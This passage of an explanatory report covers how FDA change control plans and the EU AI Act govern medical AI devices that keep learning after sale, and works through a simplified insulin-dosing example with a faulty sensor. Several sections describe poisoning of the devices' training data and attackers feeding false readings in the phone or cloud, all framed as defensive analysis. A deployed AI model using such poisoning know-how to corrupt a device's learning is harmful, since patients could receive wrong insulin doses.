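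### How many devices learn in use

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) reported that FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices. By September, FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list doesn't record whether a device's model changes in use, so these totals can't show how many devices learn or how many adapt to individual patients.

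Most medical devices probably do not keep learning once they are in use. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. The FDA's guidance still describes automatic updates as an evolving area.

A buyer can learn more from a device's labelling and public summary. FDA recommends that the labelling mention any authorised plan for future changes, and that the summary describe those changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The buyer should then ask whether the updates are automatic, because a plan can also cover ordinary releases of a fixed model.

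### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally must file a new submission with FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review specific future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission. The plan is optional, and a 2022 law lets FDA authorise it.

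FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, shows that this version still covers automatic and local changes and criteria for rollback.

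The December 2024 text divides a plan into three parts. One of its hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable.

- **The description of modifications** lists the allowed changes. The manufacturer of the warning software wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, while still detecting nearly as many unstable patients as the original did.
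- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance, including how far detection may fall below the original device's rate.
- **The impact assessment** compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

If the retrained software passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it. If the manufacturer then finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the company can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan didn't include it or specify how to test it.

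The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan can lead to legal action, including seizure of the device. Manufacturers must also make each change by the method in the plan. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but uses a different standard for the correct answers from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission, even though the plan included the change.

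### New data and automatic changes

The protocol should explain how the manufacturer will collect, label, store and control new data, and how newer records will add to or replace older ones. Test data has to stay separate from development data. If the manufacturer reuses test data, it should explain how it will keep developers from gradually tailoring the model to that data.

FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

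The manufacturer should state how often automatic changes will happen and which ones software will make without human review. It should also state which conditions justify local changes that treat one patient or hospital differently. FDA suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails" on automatic updates but gives no numbers. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, an official confirms that plans can cover devices that learn continuously and urges manufacturers to discuss automatic changes with the agency before applying.

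This advice leaves the manufacturer to decide what the boundaries should limit. A doctor would find it hard to interpret a maximum change in the model's weights. A maximum change in the recommended dose is easier to judge, but it doesn't show whether the readings behind the dose are sound. A strong plan would therefore limit both the training data and the device's output.

### What FDA says about poisoning

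The guidance treats poisoning as a problem of data control. Its questions cover how the manufacturer will prevent and detect unauthorised access to training and test data, including malicious additions or deletions meant to change the model's performance, introduce bias or overtrain the model on repeated records. They also cover how the manufacturer will trace data problems and whether it has criteria for rollback.

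These questions leave open which defence to use and how much contamination is acceptable. A manufacturer could answer them with signed sensor data, a log of which records trained each version, and a trusted reference set. But access controls alone wouldn't protect an insulin device from an authorised sensor that gives faulty readings.

A separate FDA draft from 2025 lists data poisoning among the AI risks that cyberattacks can cause (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). US law also requires makers of many internet-capable devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. The FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity in February 2026.

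### The EU's AI Act

The industry association MedTech Europe points out that AI medical devices in the EU must meet both the AI Act and the existing device regulations. The Act's high-risk requirements cover devices whose AI needs assessment by an outside body under those regulations.

If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, Article 15 of the Act requires its developer to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The developer must also address any of these feedback loops that remain. This requirement clearly applies to the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier. It applies less clearly when successful treatment makes a correct warning look false, but a manufacturer should plan for both cases.

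The same article requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", including ways to prevent, detect and respond to it. Neither the Act nor FDA sets a maximum amount of bad data.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the rules. A change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the developer specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This resembles FDA's change control plan, but Article 43 gives much less detail about what the developer has to write.

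A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rule on planned changes has little practical effect before then, because it concerns assessments against these requirements. Cuatrecasas mentions no change to the wording on feedback loops, poisoning or planned changes.

A manufacturer that lawfully put a device on the market before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. It's unclear how this would apply to a device that changes itself. The exemption for planned changes relies on a first assessment under the AI Act, which an older device may never have had, so its automatic updates may not be exempt.

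The rules could change again before 2028. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

### Experiments and reported harm

In the earlier experiments on medical data, poisoning did brief damage to the models that learned from tumour measurements and lasting damage to those that learned from hospital records. None of these models adapted to one person, so the results provide little evidence of how quickly a personal device would become inaccurate or recover.

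Mitra and colleagues focus on false readings that an attacker supplies while a device is in use. They consider such attacks the easiest to carry out and the hardest to detect. Their main example is software that helps people with diabetes manage their blood glucose. One authorised product, d-Nav, recommends insulin doses using readings that the patient types in or that a linked glucose meter or sensor sends through the cloud. An attacker might therefore alter a reading on the phone or in the cloud without touching the dosing model.

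In earlier work, the team examined 15 authorised devices from several medical fields and judged that 11 were vulnerable to false readings. They analysed the devices' models, known flaws and connections by hand, so their results show where an attack might be possible but not how often one would succeed. These attacks target a device's immediate answers, but if the device learns from its readings, the effects could outlast the attack.

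The evidence of real problems points mostly to ordinary faults. Mitra and colleagues cite a study in which over 80% of adverse event reports to the FDA about AI devices involved missing or wrongly captured data. An adverse event report doesn't prove that the device caused harm, and this figure doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model. But it does suggest that manufacturers should protect against bad sensors even if they consider an attack unlikely.

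### An insulin model with a faulty sensor

Suppose a device recommends one dose of long-acting insulin each evening and learns how much its owner needs. Insulin lowers blood glucose, which the device measures in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). In this simplified example, the owner's true morning glucose $G$ depends only on the dose $d$, in units of insulin:

$$G = 320 - 10d$$

The target is 120 mg/dL, so the right dose is 20 units. Every day, the device compares the morning reading with the target and changes the dose by one unit for each 10 mg/dL of difference.

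The owner then attaches a new sensor that reads 20% low. On the first morning, the true level is 120 but the sensor shows 96, so the device lowers the dose by 2.4 units. The next morning, the true level is 144 but the sensor shows 115, so the dose falls by about another half unit. The dose settles at 17 units, where the true level is 150 but the sensor consistently shows the target of 120.

A range check that accepts readings from 40 to 400 would miss this fault, because the faulty sensor would read below 40 only if the owner's true level fell below 50. The readings would also be consistent from day to day, so a check for sudden jumps would probably miss the fault too.

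**A finger-prick comparison** can detect a faulty sensor. The owner measures a drop of blood with a separate meter and compares the result with the sensor's reading. Suppose that, with a sound sensor, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 10%. After one comparison, an alarm set at a 12% difference would catch 79% of sensors that read 20% low, but it would also flag 23% of sound ones. If the owner averages four comparisons from different mornings, the same alarm would catch about 95% of the faulty sensors and flag about 2% of the sound ones.

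The owner shouldn't use the same meter to calibrate the sensor, because a badly made meter could then make both readings wrong by the same amount. Sugar on the owner's finger can also make the meter read high, so that an accurate sensor appears to read low.

**A cap on change per day** limits the damage before someone finds the fault, but it doesn't detect the fault itself. With a cap of 0.4 units a day, the dose takes about eight days, instead of two, to fall to 17 units. After four days, the dose is 18.4 units and the true level is 136. By then, the owner has made enough comparisons to identify the fault.

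The cap also slows recovery. If nobody notices the fault and the owner replaces the sensor, the dose takes another eight days to return to 20 units. It would be better for the device to save its dose setting whenever the owner attaches a new sensor. If that sensor turns out to be faulty, the device can go back to the saved setting and stop learning until the owner replaces the sensor. The device can't switch itself off during that time because the owner still needs insulin.

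**A fixed dose limit** restricts how far the device can change the dose. Suppose a doctor approves a range of 15 to 25 units. The faulty sensor lowers the dose only to 17, so the limit never takes effect. The limit would help with a worse fault, such as a sensor that reads 40% low. Without the limit, the dose would settle at 12 units and the true level at 200, but the limit would stop them at 15 units and 170.

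The upper limit matters more when a sensor reads high, because too much insulin can quickly cause dangerously low glucose. With a dose of 25 units, the owner's true level would be 70, a common threshold for low blood glucose, if the simple formula holds. If the owner skips a meal or exercises, the same dose could lower the level further, so the range doesn't guarantee safety.

| Problem | Range check | Four finger-prick comparisons | Cap of 0.4 units a day | Dose limit of 15–25 units |
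|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false reading of 5 mg/dL | Rejects it | Unlikely to coincide with it | Would limit the change to 0.4 units | Would stop the dose at 15 units |
| Sensor reads 20% low | Accepts it | Catch about 95% of cases | Slows the error from two days to eight | Has no effect |
| Sensor reads 40% low | Accepts most readings | Catch nearly every case | Slows the error from two days to 13 | Stops the dose at 15 units instead of 12 |
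| Owner's real need rises to 28 units | Accepts the readings, correctly | Show that the sensor is sound | Delays a necessary increase | Stops the dose three units too low |

The fault can spread if the company also trains a shared model that suggests starting doses for new patients. Suppose the company has 10,000 patients who each need 20 units of insulin, and a bad batch of sensors leads 500 of their devices to settle at 17. The average dose falls by only 0.75%, which nobody would notice. But if 400 of those 500 patients live in a country with only 1,000 patients, the average there falls by 6%. A model that sets starting doses by country would then recommend doses that are too low for new patients there, even if their sensors work properly.

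The company should therefore check which sensor batch each record came from before adding it to the shared training data. It can also withhold an owner's data until their sensor has passed its comparisons, while their device keeps adapting within its limits. The shared model then learns more slowly, but a new patient's device is less likely to start with errors learned from someone else's faulty sensor.

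### Patients unlike the study group

The last row of the table shows how narrow limits can cause harm. Some medicines, such as steroids, can sharply raise a person's need for insulin. If the owner's need rises from 20 to 28 units, the device takes 13 days to reach 25 and then stops increasing the dose. The owner's glucose remains at 150, as high as it was with the sensor that read 20% low, even though the readings are now correct.

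The device can't distinguish these situations using sensor readings alone, but it can by comparing them with finger-prick readings. If the meter and sensor agree and the dose is still approaching its limit, the device should alert a doctor, who can approve a new range. The doctor may also need to raise the dose immediately instead of waiting for the daily cap to allow it.

Limits based on the original study group are worse for people who were never like that group. Suppose nearly everyone in the study needed 15 to 25 units, but a new patient needs 60. A universal limit of 25 would make the device useless or dangerous for that patient. A limit of 25% either side of a dose the doctor has approved would allow 15 to 25 units for a patient approved for 20, and 45 to 75 for one approved for 60. The daily cap could also be a percentage, so 2% would be 0.4 units for the first patient and 1.2 for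 the second.

The dose range depends on a sound starting dose. If the doctor sets that dose using the same faulty sensor, the whole range will be wrong. The doctor should therefore use measurements independent of that sensor when approving the first dose and any later change to the range.

A shared model may also keep performing badly for patients with unusual records if the learning boundary excludes those records. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will limit this effect when quality checks remove data, and whether they plan to collect extra data from particular groups. It also asks which high-risk groups need separate tests and how the manufacturer will detect a decline in performance for any of them after release.

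A plan's overall pass mark might not reveal such a decline. Suppose a company tests its patient-warning software on 1,000 people who became unstable, 50 of whom have a rare condition. The old version detected 45 of the 50, and the new one detects 35. If nothing else changes, the overall detection rate falls by one percentage point. The new version would pass under a plan that allows a two-point drop, although it misses three times as many patients with the condition.

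The company may also need many more patients to measure the detection rate precisely. With 50 patients who have the condition and a true detection rate of 90%, the estimate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Reducing this to about 3 points takes roughly 400 such patients. If only 5% of unstable patients have the condition, the company would have to collect data from 8,000 unstable patients as they come in to find 400 with it, so it makes more sense to seek out patients who have it.

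FDA's guidance allows plans to improve a model for patients who were underrepresented in its original data. In the guidance's ventilator example, the company starts with too little data on patients with a particular condition. It later retrains the model on new data from them, checks the recommendations against patients' outcomes, and releases the update only at hospitals where it applies. The company doesn't need a new submission because it specified the change and the tests in its plan.

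A manufacturer can use a change control plan to retrain a device only for patients within its approved population. If FDA has authorised a device for adults, the manufacturer can't retrain it on children's data and start using it for children without making a new submission. Manufacturers should therefore consider, before the first application, which patients the proposed population leaves out.

Another obstacle is that a company may need sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health data, to discover that a model works badly for one group. The EU's amended AI Act now allows companies to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, protect the sensitive data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A company therefore can't rely on this permission alone to keep a permanent reference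 set for testing later updates.

A medical company could apply Yamada and colleagues' method of human review separately to each patient group to see whether its learning boundary rejects good records from one group more often than from others. Small groups would need a larger sample, and the reviewers would need a reliable way to check the readings, such as a laboratory blood test. Where no reliable check is available, the company can let the device adapt to the individual under a doctor's supervision but keep the data out of the shared model.
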